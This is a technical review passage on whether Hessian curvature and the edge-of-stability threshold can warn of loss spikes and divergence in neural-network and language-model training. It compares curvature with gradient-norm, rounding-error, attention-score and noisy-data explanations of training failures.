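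Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, followed one such cycle in a small image classifier trained with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness reached the threshold at epoch 131 and dropped steeply around epoch 149, and the run was stable again by epoch 154. When they blocked updates along every eigenvector whose eigenvalue exceeded 2/η, the run became stable, and when they allowed updates only along those eigenvectors, it became unstable. This is strong evidence that the directions above the threshold cause the oscillation.

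Damian and colleagues assume that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold. Farid's transformer had several, and Cohen and colleagues saw the next few eigenvalues also level off near 2/η, so the numbers above indicate the trend but don't predict how a real network will behave.

Recovery also depends on how the loss grows away from the valley floor. *Rod Flow* and *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* both study losses that grow more slowly than a quadratic. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves that gradient descent on such a loss does not blow up, even at learning rates too large for it to converge. *Rod Flow* (2026) works out the size of the swing for the one-parameter loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, which settles where

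w² = (S − 2/η)/Q

With a learning rate of 0.01, S = 250 and Q = 5,000, the parameter ends up jumping between 0.1 and −0.1 forever. However, beyond a distance of 0.22 from the minimum, the loss slopes downward away from it, and a parameter that gets that far leaves the valley.

Reversing the sign of the last term makes the curvature increase with distance from the minimum, so growing oscillations no longer level off. With S = 190 and Q = 1,000, the curvature at the minimum is below the threshold of 200, yet any oscillation with amplitude above 0.1 grows without limit. A monitor that measured curvature only at the minimum would miss this instability.

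### A crossing step by step

The two-parameter loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is simple enough to follow through a whole crossing. Call r = w₁w₂ − 1 the residual. The gradient is (rw₂, rw₁), so one step gives

new w₁ = w₁ − ηrw₂

new w₂ = w₂ − ηrw₁

Squaring both and subtracting, the terms in r cancel and leave

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (w₁² − w₂²) × (1 − η²r²)

The floor of the valley is the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where the sharpness is w₁² + w₂² = √((w₁² − w₂²)² + 4). This is lowest, at 2, when w₁ and w₂ are both 1. Every step with a nonzero residual r and |ηr| < 1 shrinks the difference between w₁² and w₂², which moves the run toward a flatter part of the floor, whichever side of the valley it is on.

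The difference changes only because the steps are finite. With infinitely small steps it would stay constant, and *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) uses this fact to predict the early path of gradient descent in a related model.

The run starts just off the floor at (2, 0.51) with a learning rate of 0.5, so the threshold is 4. The last column of the table gives the sharpness at the point on the floor with the same difference of squares.

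| Step | Loss | Sharpness at the current point | Sharpness on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0.0019 | 4.32 | 4.23 |
| 19 | 0.0114 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| 20 | 0.0124 | 4.39 | 4.14 |
| 25 | 0.0205 | 3.76 | 4.02 |
| 26 | 0.0187 | 4.31 | 3.99 |
| 34 | 0.0075 | 4.01 | 3.81 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 3.79 | 3.76 |

At first the residual grows by about 12 percent a step, but the floor hardly gets flatter because the factor 1 − η²r² is almost 1. Most of the flattening happens around step 25, when the residual is about 0.2 in size and each step removes 1 percent of the difference. By then the loss is a hundred times its starting value. At step 26 the sharpness on the floor drops below 4, and the swings then die out. The run ends near (1.86, 0.54).

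The sharpness values in the third column can mislead any monitor, because the parameters cross the valley at every step and one side is sharper than the other. On odd-numbered steps, the exact sharpness is below 4 from step 19 onward, while the loss is still climbing toward its peak. On even-numbered steps, it stays above 4 until step 34, long after the run has begun to recover. A monitor that measures every 100 steps always samples the same side of such an oscillation. Averaging measurements from two successive steps largely removes the error but doubles the computation.

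This run ends 6 percent below the threshold and never crosses it again. In neural networks, by contrast, progressive sharpening keeps bringing the curvature back to the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, point out that on well-understood losses such as matrix factorization, which the loss here resembles, sharpness often ends further below 2/η than it does in real networks.

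Recovery also requires that flatter minima exist. In this model, the sharpness at the minima is never below 2, so none of them is stable at a learning rate above 1. Kalra, He and Barkeshli show that a run can then settle into a permanent oscillation, which becomes chaotic as the learning rate increases.

### Catapults in the first steps

A run can also begin far above the threshold. A catapult may then carry it to a flatter region within a few steps.

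Changing the target in the two-parameter loss from 1 to 0 gives the simplest example. For the loss ½(w₁w₂)², let f = w₁w₂ and T = w₁² + w₂². One step gives

new T = T − ηf²(4 − ηT)

so T falls whenever it is below 4/η. From (2.4, 0.4) at a learning rate of 0.5, T starts at 5.92, between 2/η = 4 and 4/η = 8. Over three steps the loss goes from 0.46 to 1.38, then 1.47, then 0.016, while T drops to 0.51. Above 4/η, Kalra, He and Barkeshli note, training diverges. For this loss, then, a monitor needs only one more number: a crossing by less than a factor of two is harmless and a larger one is fatal.

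Real networks do not share that factor. In *Phase diagram of early training dynamics in deep networks*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2023) measured the sharpness of image classifiers before training and tried learning rates up to the point of divergence. In a wide, shallow convolutional network, the loss first rose at a learning rate of 2.82 divided by the initial sharpness, and training diverged only above 17.14 divided by the initial sharpness. In a narrower network with twice as many layers, the figures were 36.75 and 48.50. The deeper network could therefore start with a sharpness 18 times the stability threshold without the loss rising in the first ten steps.

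The reason is that sharpness tends to fall at the start of training in such networks, and falls further at larger learning rates. The limits also vary between random initializations, especially in deep, narrow networks. An alarm that compares the sharpness with 2/η in the first few steps would be nearly useless for these models. It would work better when sharpness rises from the start, which Kalra, He and Barkeshli observed in networks with small initial weights.

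### What happens in language-model pre-training

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the quadratic approximation on language models directly. They trained GPT-style models of 43 million to 787 million parameters with AdamW and examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. (The ICLR abstract of the same paper gives 1.7 billion as the largest size.)

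At each checkpoint, Cai and colleagues replaced the loss of every minibatch with its quadratic approximation, froze Adam's preconditioner and simulated further training. On the unaltered quadratic, the simulation diverged at every learning rate because of negative curvature. The real runs stayed stable, a mismatch the researchers call the "edge of convexity".

They measured the negative curvature with a power iteration that draws a fresh minibatch for every Hessian-vector product. When they ran Lanczos on ten different minibatches, the top eigenvectors agreed closely, but the bottom ones were nearly perpendicular. After warmup, the true negative curvature was less than a tenth of the largest positive curvature. If this holds for larger models, a sharpness monitor that uses power iteration with enough data will rarely converge to a negative eigenvalue, and the spread λ₁ − λₙ in the error bounds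 will be only slightly larger than the sharpness.

Cai and colleagues then added just enough positive curvature to cancel the negative part and repeated the simulation over a range of learning rates. They took the lowest rate at which the simulation exploded as their estimate of the critical learning rate. At many checkpoints, this estimate was close to the learning rate in use. In one example, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and exploded at 1.2 times. These healthy runs were at the edge of stability, as the full-batch image classifiers had been.

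The edge disappeared in two situations. The first was after a cut in the learning rate, which left the critical learning rate well above the new one. The two moved back together after some cuts, but after a large enough cut the gap lasted for the rest of the run. The second was with small minibatches, where the simulation remained bounded at every learning rate they tried, except early in training. The minibatch result is harder to interpret because they also reduced the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. It also differs from what Andreyev and Beneventano found in small image classifiers, where batch sharpness settled near 2/η at every batch size.

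Crossing the threshold is more informative late in a run, after the learning rate has decayed, because the curvature in a healthy run is usually well below the threshold by then.

Cai and colleagues also found a regime far beyond the edge. At a peak learning rate of 0.04, the critical learning rate was only about a tenth of the one in use, and the final loss was higher than at better settings. So how far the learning rate exceeds the critical value is informative about harm, although the harm they measured was a worse final model, not a loss spike.

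Their method is a research tool. By their count, a Hessian-vector product takes about three times as long as a gradient, so a 50-step simulation takes as long as about 150 gradient computations, and they need a separate simulation for every learning rate they try. Rare tokens can also distort the measurement. Adam's running average of squared gradients is tiny for a token the model has seldom seen, so the preconditioned curvature is huge when that token appears in the measurement data. To guard against this, they used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257 and discarded sequences with rare tokens. A monitor on an ordinary model would need a similar filter. Otherwise, one rare token could set off an alarm, even though Adam limits the damage by adding the new gradient to its average before it takes the step.

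### Harmless and harmful crossings

The size of the excess is the obvious thing to look at. The table compares it with what happened afterward.

| Run | Sharpness divided by its threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (Farid) | 1.05 to 1.14 for several eigenvalues | Keeps training |
| Two-parameter loss with target 0 | 1 to 2 | Catapult, then recovery |
| Same loss | Above 2 | Divergence |
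| Shallow image classifier, at the start (Kalra and Barkeshli) | 1.4 to 8.6 | Catapult, then recovery |
| Deep image classifier, at the start (Kalra and Barkeshli) | 18 to 24 | Catapult, then recovery |
| Language model at an excessive learning rate (Cai and colleagues) | About 10 (learning rate divided by its critical value) | Worse final loss |

No single cutoff fits these cases. Setting it 20 percent above the threshold would have prevented the false alarm for Farid's transformer, but the deep classifier's initial sharpness exceeded the threshold by far more than that without harm. The cutoff has to come from earlier runs of a similar model at the same stage of training.

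How long the curvature stays above the threshold also matters, because the oscillations compound as they grow. In experiments with Adam, Bai and colleagues saw only small oscillations when the curvature exceeded the threshold briefly, but spikes when it stayed above.

Sharpness can stay above the threshold without training diverging, as it did with Farid's transformer. The curvature along the step the transformer took was 2/η, so its oscillations had stopped growing. Measuring curvature along the gradient as well as sharpness could therefore help distinguish this steady state from the early phase of divergence.

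Sharpness is less useful for judging when an instability has passed. *The instabilities of large learning rate training* (Wang and Roberts, 2023) divides instabilities in an image classifier into a heating phase and a cooling phase. The loss and the gradient norm clearly marked the change from one phase to the other, but sharpness matched it only roughly.

The rate at which sharpness rises has the clearest backing in theory. In Damian and colleagues' equations, sharpening a hundred times as fast produced a hundred times as much extra loss and left a tenth as many steps to react. A sudden increase in the learning rate works the same way, because it puts the run above the threshold at once. A warm-started estimate also lags most during a fast rise, if the new curvature lies along a direction the monitor has not been tracking.

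## Curvature readings in large language-model runs

Healthy runs can be at the stability threshold, so theory alone can't show whether curvature gives a useful warning in a large language model. A few research groups have measured curvature in runs that failed, or in models with a billion parameters or more. They found that curvature often surges around the time training fails, but none tested it as an alarm.

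### Early evidence from failed runs

Some of the clearest cases in Gilmer and colleagues' 2021 experiments come from one image classifier that they trained with and without warmup, an initial period when the learning rate rises gradually from zero.

At a learning rate of 0.1, where the threshold 2/η is 20, this classifier diverged within 3 steps from its standard starting weights. With a warmup of 1,000 steps, its sharpness gradually fell and training succeeded. Training also succeeded without warmup when the starting weights had low curvature, although the sharpness then climbed to about 20. In another run, the sharpness began below the threshold but soon crossed it, and the run diverged around step 90.

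A warning at the crossing would have come fewer than 90 steps before that failure. Gilmer and colleagues used 40 Lanczos products for each measurement on an image classifier. If a product takes as long as two gradient computations, one measurement takes about as long as 80 training steps. A live monitor using this method could therefore have finished measuring only as the run failed.

The comparison between failed and successful runs is also retrospective. For each failed run, Gilmer and colleagues plotted the last sharpness they recorded before the loss became "not a number". This shows that curvature was high near the end, but not how long it had been high or how often an equally high reading was not followed by failure. During warmup, the sharpness of several successful runs stayed close to 2/η, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off in those runs too.

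They used 2/η as the threshold even though they trained with momentum. Some of their models used Nesterov momentum of 0.9, for which the full-batch threshold is 1.36/η. The difference hardly affects the overall pattern, because the learning rates varied by orders of magnitude, but it would matter for an alarm.

They also trained three transformers with Adam, each with a different warmup length. Training became unstable just as the preconditioned sharpness crossed about 40/η. They chose that threshold to fit the data, which would normally make it weak evidence, but the momentum recursion gives a similar value, 38/η, so the fit is probably not a coincidence.

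### Three depths at one learning rate

Ramasinghe and colleagues, at the company Pluralis Research, tracked curvature in much larger models. They trained Llama-style language models with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) on web text from the FineWeb dataset. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about a million tokens. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.008, then fell linearly. They estimated curvature using five warm-started power iterations per step.

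The 8-layer model had low, steady curvature and trained smoothly. In the 16-layer and 32-layer models, plain and preconditioned sharpness surged during warmup, and both runs diverged.

The peak learning rate of 0.008 made failure likely. Ramasinghe and colleagues used the same rate to compare stabilization methods, and explain there that they set it high to lower the stability threshold. It is 20 times the 0.0004 they describe as common for Llama-style models. With AdamW at b = 0.9, the threshold for preconditioned sharpness is 38/η, where η is the learning rate. This gives 4,750 at 0.008 and 95,000 at 0.0004.

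Warmup would have brought these runs closer to instability even if their curvature had stayed constant, because the threshold falls as the learning rate rises. It drops from 19,000 at step 500 to 9,500 at step 1,000 and 4,750 at step 2,000. A monitor that shows only the curvature would not show this drop.

Ramasinghe and colleagues report that the deeper models crossed the stability boundary. However, their plots of curvature alongside loss use normalized curvature, so readers can see when it surged but not how it compared with 38/η.

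The paper describes the curvature surges and the instabilities as coinciding, but gives no lead time or false-alarm rate in its main text or appendices. The curvature may have risen before, with or after the loss. If large steps first moved the parameters into a sharper part of the loss landscape, the instability caused the surge, and a monitor would have reported it too late. Minibatch noise adds more uncertainty because the paper does not specify how much data each Hessian-vector product used. A search for the largest curvature on a single minibatch tends to overestimate the full-batch sharpness.

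They also don't report how much the monitoring slowed training. They count each Hessian-vector product as about two backward passes, so computing five at every step would add about ten to the usual one. Their runs show that this is feasible at a billion parameters, as they claim, but not that the extra computation would be acceptable over a whole pre-training run.

The three models had the same width, so depth probably explains the difference between them. Adding layers changes the curvature, but it also adds parameters and gives errors more layers in which to grow, so this comparison can't show that curvature made the deeper models fail.

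### Why Adam did not prevent the surges

Adam partly counteracts a rise in curvature, because larger gradients raise v, its running average of squared gradients. In close-ups of the three runs, Ramasinghe and colleagues saw Adam's scaling reduce the preconditioned sharpness when the plain sharpness spiked. They give three reasons why this reduction is not always enough.

The first is the delay in v at β₂ = 0.999, which is worst for moderate surges in the gradient because v responds much faster to very large ones. If one parameter's gradient is suddenly 32 times its usual size, its square is about 1,000 times v, and v doubles in a single step.

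Adam also scales each parameter's update separately, while a sharp direction can involve many parameters at once. If a direction is spread evenly over a million parameters, each parameter's gradient is only a thousandth of the gradient along that direction, so the run can be unstable there without any single v rising much.

Momentum is the third reason. It can carry the parameters across the valley for several steps after v has begun to rise.

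In another 1-billion-parameter run, the preconditioned sharpness settled into a narrow band after the early surges and stayed there. This is expected at the edge of stability, and it suggests that the risk of the instability studied in these experiments is greatest early in training.

### Architecture warm-up

Ramasinghe and colleagues used these measurements to design a remedy, which they call architecture warm-up. Since deeper models had higher curvature and the threshold is lowest when the learning rate peaks, the method starts with half the layers and adds the rest after the learning-rate warmup, in four groups 500 steps apart.

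Until a layer opens, almost all its weights are zero and the optimizer does not update them, so the layer passes its input through unchanged. Curvature readings inspired the method, and the paper describes a version in which layers open once the curvature meets some criterion, but the experiments opened them on a fixed schedule.

The method as the paper describes it has a problem, because training can't change a layer whose weights all start at zero. In a tiny layer that adds w₁w₂x to its input x, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so when both are zero, neither changes. The same is true of the attention and feed-forward parts of a Llama-style layer, where every gradient contains a factor that is zero.

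Either the experiments departed from the description, for example by starting some weights slightly away from zero, or the added layers never learned anything. In the second case, the 16-layer model with architecture warm-up was effectively an 8-layer model, which was already stable at this learning rate. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that opening all the layers at once worked about as well as opening them in stages. They attribute this to the gradual growth of the new weights, but the two methods would also perform alike if the new layers did nothing.

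The next table gives their main comparison, which used 16-layer models with a billion parameters and a peak learning rate of 0.008. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. QK-Norm, QK-Clip and Softcap are existing methods that limit the scores inside attention layers.

| Dataset | No added method | QK-Norm | QK-Clip | Softcap | Architecture warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
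| FineWeb | Diverged | 49.88 | Diverged | 51.41 | 25.02 |
| DCLM | 165.62 | 61.57 | Diverged | 43.38 | 22.64 |
| OLMo-Mix | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | 18.54 |

Architecture warm-up was the only method that trained stably on all three datasets, and its perplexity was about half that of the next best method on the first two. Its lead over the next best method was much smaller on a longer FineWeb run of 25 billion tokens, where perplexity was 18.35 for architecture warm-up, 20.28 for QK-Norm and 32.44 for Softcap.

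These results show that architecture warm-up tolerates a learning rate at which the other methods struggle, but not that it trains a better model, because an engineer would choose a suitable learning rate for each method. At the ordinary rate of 0.0004, a model with architecture warm-up and no learning-rate warmup learned about as well as a standard model with learning-rate warmup. Architecture warm-up might still protect against a badly chosen learning rate.

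In a separate test at several peak learning rates, the preconditioned sharpness stayed bounded with architecture warm-up and escalated without it. The method seems to control curvature as intended, although this result, too, would be expected if the model had stayed at half depth.

### A long rise in OLMo-2

Curvature can also rise for most of a successful run. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness, a curvature measure found by trying different step sizes, on public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Its developers trained it in two stages, first on 4 trillion tokens of mostly web text and then on 50 billion tokens from a more selective mix. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in the first stage, then rose through the rest of that stage and the second.

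The threshold 2/η was rising too, so this rise is not a warning. After 2,000 steps of warmup, the learning rate η followed a cosine curve that would have reached a tenth of its peak at 5 trillion tokens. The developers stopped at 4 trillion, where the learning rate was about 19 percent of its peak and 2/η was about 5.4 times its lowest value. In the second stage the learning rate fell to zero, so the threshold rose without limit.

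For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.001 and the critical sharpness is 1,000, half the threshold of 2,000. If the learning rate then falls to 0.00019, the threshold rises to about 10,500. A critical sharpness of 3,000 would then be three times the earlier value but less than 30 percent of the threshold, so the run would be safer. A monitor should therefore show curvature as a fraction of the current threshold.

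The OLMo-2 readings don't give that fraction accurately. Kalra and colleagues used batches of about 65,000 tokens, roughly a sixtieth of the size used in training, and they acknowledge that this changes the threshold. They also lacked Adam's running averages from the original run, so they rebuilt them over 100 steps with the parameters held fixed, then averaged the critical sharpness over another 100 such steps.

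Holding the parameters fixed may make the readings too high. With fixed parameters, the gradient across the valley doesn't alternate in sign as it does in a live run near the threshold, so momentum cancels less of it and the update keeps a larger component along the sharp direction. None of this should hide a trend that lasts as long as the one in OLMo-2, but the values can't be used to judge how close the run came to instability.

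Checkpoints are also a poor way to study spikes. In the first phase of pre-training for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, half the spike episodes lasted four steps or fewer. A series of checkpoints would miss most such episodes and the steps just before them.

Kalra and colleagues tested one prediction from curvature, though it concerned forgetting rather than loss spikes. For further training of OLMo-2 on a mixture of web text and mathematics, they measured how large a step could be before it raised the loss on each of several tasks. A mixture with about 70 percent web text allowed the largest step without raising the loss on any task.

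They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various mixtures and learning rates. The best balance between mathematics and general knowledge came at about 60 percent web text and a learning rate of 0.00003, close to the prediction. Mathematics scores were usually highest at learning rates above the limit measured for web text, but general knowledge scores were lower there. Exceeding the limit predicted a change in the model, but whether the change was harmful depended on the model's purpose.

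### The first steps of pre-training

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the early fall in curvature seen in OLMo-2. They trained Llama-style models with 93 million and 170 million parameters using AdamW, shortened the warmup to 16 steps, and tried five peak learning rates between about 0.0005 and 0.008. Near the end of warmup, the loss spiked and then stopped improving for a while, and higher learning rates produced higher spikes.

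They then used the Lanczos algorithm to follow the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in the runs with a peak of about 0.001. The sharpness was very low before training, jumped after the first update, and then fell steeply. A reading at step 0 would therefore have been badly misleading, as it was for some of the models Gilmer and colleagues trained. Zhou and colleagues found the same early fall in models with 270 million and 530 million parameters, in GPT-2, and with two other optimizers.

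They conclude that the learning rate should stay low until the sharpness has fallen. Their other experiments fit this explanation. At the highest learning rate, shorter warmups made spikes more likely. With no warmup and a smaller batch, the spikes were even larger and came almost immediately. Spikes also appeared with Muon, so they are not specific to AdamW.

The evidence that curvature caused the spikes is less direct. Zhou and colleagues measured the plain Hessian, so their readings can't show whether spikes under AdamW began at the stability threshold. Their explanation is still plausible, because the preconditioned sharpness also fell during warmup in the GPT-style model of Kalra and colleagues.

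Zhou and colleagues also plot the loss along a random direction and find that the valley widens as training proceeds. The widening is weak evidence about the sharpness, because the expected curvature in a random direction is the average eigenvalue of the Hessian rather than the largest.

Their explanation of the plateaus is even weaker. They prove that the guaranteed drop in loss per step shrinks to zero as the learning rate approaches the threshold, and infer that progress should stall there. But a step can reduce the loss by more than the guaranteed amount, and models trained at the edge of stability keep learning.

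For peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.004, the warmup length that gave the best validation loss grew in proportion to the peak, so the learning rate rose by about 0.000004 per step in each case. This proportionality did not hold at the highest peak, about 0.008, where the best warmup was 1,024 steps, the same as for 0.004.

The rule may not carry over to deeper models either. Ramasinghe and colleagues raised their learning rate at almost exactly the same speed, 0.008 over 2,000 steps, and their 16-layer and 32-layer models diverged. Zhou and colleagues used 8 layers and minibatches more than seven times as large, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an engineer can't copy a safe warmup from a small model without checking it.

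### Early flattening and progressive sharpening

Zhou and colleagues describe the early fall in sharpness as contrary to progressive sharpening. Both can occur at different times in the same run, as they did in OLMo-2. Progressive sharpening occurs while the sharpness is below the threshold. Oscillations lower the sharpness if it starts above the threshold or if a rising learning rate brings the threshold down to the same level.

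Gilmer and colleagues found that raising the learning rate η during warmup lowered the sharpness of their models, which followed 2/η downward and fell more slowly when the warmup was longer. The learning rate may therefore have caused part of the early fall in curvature in the runs of Zhou and colleagues. They measured curvature in runs with a 16-step warmup, where the learning rate reached its peak almost immediately, so they can't separate this effect from flattening that would have happened anyway.

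The later rise also depends on the learning-rate schedule. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warmup in their main experiments, whereas OLMo-2's learning rate fell for most of the run, which allowed the sharpness to grow. Gilmer and colleagues did not see progressive sharpening in the transformers they trained on language modeling with stochastic gradient descent.

### Association, prediction and cause

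The association between curvature and early failure is fairly well established, having appeared with different model sizes, optimizers and kinds of data, and in experiments by separate groups. But these experiments looked for high curvature mainly in runs that failed. Cai et al. and Chen et al. found healthy language-model runs at or near their thresholds, so crossing a threshold does not by itself distinguish a failing run from a successful one. A sudden surge in curvature might, but nobody has measured how often surges occur in successful runs.

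To test whether curvature readings predict spikes, researchers would have to fix an alarm rule in advance, apply it to new runs, and count the missed spikes and false alarms. Because serious spikes are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. The largest K2-Horizon model trained for about 450,000 steps and needed 35 rollbacks after spikes. An alarm that caught all 35 spikes but also went off falsely once every 1,000 steps would produce about 450 false alarms, and only about 7 percent of its warnings would be correct.

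Testing whether high curvature causes instability requires changing the curvature while holding other things fixed. Shortening the warmup produces spikes, but it changes the size of every early step in every direction. Architecture warm-up changes the model. Wang and Roberts came closer with a small image classifier, which trained stably when they blocked updates along the directions where curvature exceeded the threshold. A similar experiment on a language model would be much more convincing than another plot of curvature next to the loss.

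A curvature reading would be most valuable late in training. The failures that Ramasinghe and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues studied began during or just after warmup, whereas K2-Horizon's largest model got stuck near step 200,000. Farid lists catapults and escapes from one low-loss region to another as possible explanations for spikes in large runs, besides crossings of the stability threshold.

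## Loss spikes with other causes, and rival warning signals

Some training failures begin with a fault that doesn't change the curvature of the loss, at least at first, so a curvature monitor could miss them. Monitoring curvature also takes far more computation than some other warning signals. The gradient norm, which is the length of the gradient, needs the least computation because training already computes the gradient at every step.

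### The gradient norm

The gradient norm responds to the same instability as the sharpness, but later. In the earlier example of a quadratic with eigenvalues 20 and 1, the sharpness is above the threshold from the start, and the loss begins to rise after step 17. The gradient norm falls until step 12, because the gradient's component along the low-curvature direction is shrinking. It then starts to rise, five steps before the loss does, and by step 17 it has grown by about half from its minimum.

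Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023), in *Spike No More*, assumed that sudden growth in the gradient norm causes loss spikes, because they had seen the two together in early experiments. They derived an upper limit on the norm for transformers and tested starting weights that keep this limit low. Models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained without spikes when they started from these weights. The result supports the method as a way to prevent spikes, but it doesn't show how far ahead of a spike the norm rises.

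*K2-Horizon* has better evidence on timing. To define a spike, the K2 Team compared the loss at each step with its median over a recent window (1 percent of the run):

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The denominator estimates the usual fluctuation of the loss, and the factor 1.4826 makes it equal the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a bell curve. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. This definition catches even small rises in the loss. For example, a single-step spike from 0.89 to 1.07 had a z of about 15, so a rise of about 0.06 would have counted as a spike at that point in the run.

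By this count, the largest model had 154 spikes in the training that produced its final version and another 222 on branches the team discarded after returning to a checkpoint. Some of those 222 were repeats of the same spike. The team normally responded to a spike by resuming from the latest checkpoint, so some of the discarded spikes might have passed on their own.

The team then modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm over the preceding steps, accounting for how recent and frequent earlier spikes had been and how long the run had gone without a restart. Only the norm in the last ten steps was clearly associated with spikes. Each one-standard-deviation increase in its logarithm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of pre-training and by 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable to the prediction.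 The team warns that even the late rise may be part of the spike itself.

A factor of 1.9 is too small for a useful alarm. In the first phase, the training that the team kept had a spike about once every 2,500 steps. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds of a spike by about 7, to roughly 1 in 370 at each step. An engineer who intervened at every such reading would nearly always do so when no spike was coming.

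The timing of the spikes is weak evidence of their cause. In the runs with a constant learning rate, 43 to 67 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. In the smallest model, whose learning rate decayed, 91 percent did. Most spikes in *K2-V2*, which also used a decaying learning rate, came early. The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate is the reason for the difference. This would fit an instability caused by curvature, since a falling learning rate raises the stability threshold. But smaller steps would also slow other faults, and the team's analysis doesn't include curvature.

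### Rounding error in the output layer

Farid lists several other proposed causes of spikes, including attention scores that grow too large and output values that diverge. Experiments from 2026 show how diverging output values can ruin a run.

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 100 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adam makes the average logit drift because it scales the steps for different tokens' weights by different amounts.

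Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, point out that this drift is harmless in exact arithmetic but not in bfloat16. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart near 1 but 0.5 apart near 100. Logits of 100.0 and 100.2 therefore both round to 100, which erases the 22 percent difference in probability between the two tokens.

They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the usual compute-optimal amount, and varied the precision of the last layer. They ran each precision with five random seeds and a peak learning rate of 0.1.

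| Last layer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Stored and computed in bfloat16 | Diverged first |
| Stored in 32 bits, computed in bfloat16 | Diverged later |
| Stored and computed in 32 bits | Stable |

The logits grew in all three settings. In the runs that failed, their rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. The researchers call these failures "time-bomb spikes" because a run can look healthy for most of training, then fail and never recover.

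The 32-bit runs were stable at the same learning rate, which is strong evidence that rounding error caused the failures. However, the researchers deliberately used a high rate, and they acknowledge that spikes in ordinary large runs may behave differently.

They measured logits and rounding error, but even exact curvature measurements would not have revealed the drift. Adding the same vector to every token's output weights never changes the loss, whatever the values of the other parameters, so it doesn't change the gradient, the Hessian or any other derivative of the loss. Because the gradient stays the same, so does Adam's rescaling, and the preconditioned sharpness gives no warning. A curvature monitor could respond only after rounding errors had moved the model to a sharper region of the loss.

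### Faulty gradients in low-precision attention

In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced another late failure to FlashAttention-3, a version of the fused attention program. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. Training was healthy for the first 25 billion, but then the gradient norm began to grow and eventually reached a thousand times its earlier size. The loss ended 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention.

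To find the cause, they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the gradients of two attention layers in 32-bit arithmetic, leaving the model's outputs and loss unchanged. The gradient norm fell by a factor of more than 100, which showed that almost all of the gradient had been numerical error.

Part of the error arises because rounding leaves a small remainder in a sum that should be zero. In exact arithmetic, the gradients with respect to one token's attention scores add up to zero, which cancels anything that all the keys (the vectors the token is compared with) have in common. In an example with four keys that share a coordinate of 65,536, rounding one entry from 1 + 3/1024 to 1 changes one coordinate of the gradient from 0 to −24. The error grows as the keys get larger, and the faulty gradients make the keys larger still.

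The attention scores were an early sign of trouble: the typical score in the two layers was over 5,000 at 23.1 billion tokens, about 2 billion before the gradient norm began to grow. With accurate gradients, it was below 10 even at 33.6 billion tokens. The gradient norm was also useful in this slow failure, unlike in K2-Horizon, but it did not reveal a milder version of the fault. After a partial repair, the norm stayed small to the end of training, although the errors in some gradients in the affected layers were still larger than the gradients themselves.

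Chen, Dong and colleagues don't report curvature. Measuring it would have been difficult, because a finite-difference Hessian-vector product subtracts two gradients, and if both are wrong, the resulting Rayleigh quotient is no longer a lower bound on the sharpness. Switching FlashAttention off for the measurement would give the correct curvature but exclude the faulty program. The extreme attention scores may also have changed the true curvature, so a curvature monitor might still have reacted, but there is no measurement to show it.

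### Noisy data

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) mixed random tokens into clean training text. They trained models of 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds per setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

None of the runs on clean text diverged. With noise, divergence became more common as the share of noise and model size increased, and depth mattered much more than width. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15 percent of runs when 5 percent of the tokens were noise. Random tokens destabilized training more when they came from a small set, such as five tokens, than when they came from the whole vocabulary.

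The researchers also compared these failures with ones they caused by raising the learning rate. At step 1,000, the maximum attention score was above about 1,800 in settings where noise made some runs diverge, and above about 4,000 in settings where a high learning rate did. These thresholds can help diagnose a failure, but they are a poor warning for a single run because some runs above them trained normally. Normalizing the vectors that produce the attention scores prevented every divergence, even at 70 percent noise, where all 20 runs had failed without it.

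The study covers attention scores, weights, activations and gradient norms, but not curvature. Unlike rounding error, noisy data changes the loss itself, so it could cause divergence by raising curvature. Ramasinghe and colleagues also saw curvature surge in deeper models. A curvature monitor might therefore warn of divergence that starts with noisy data.

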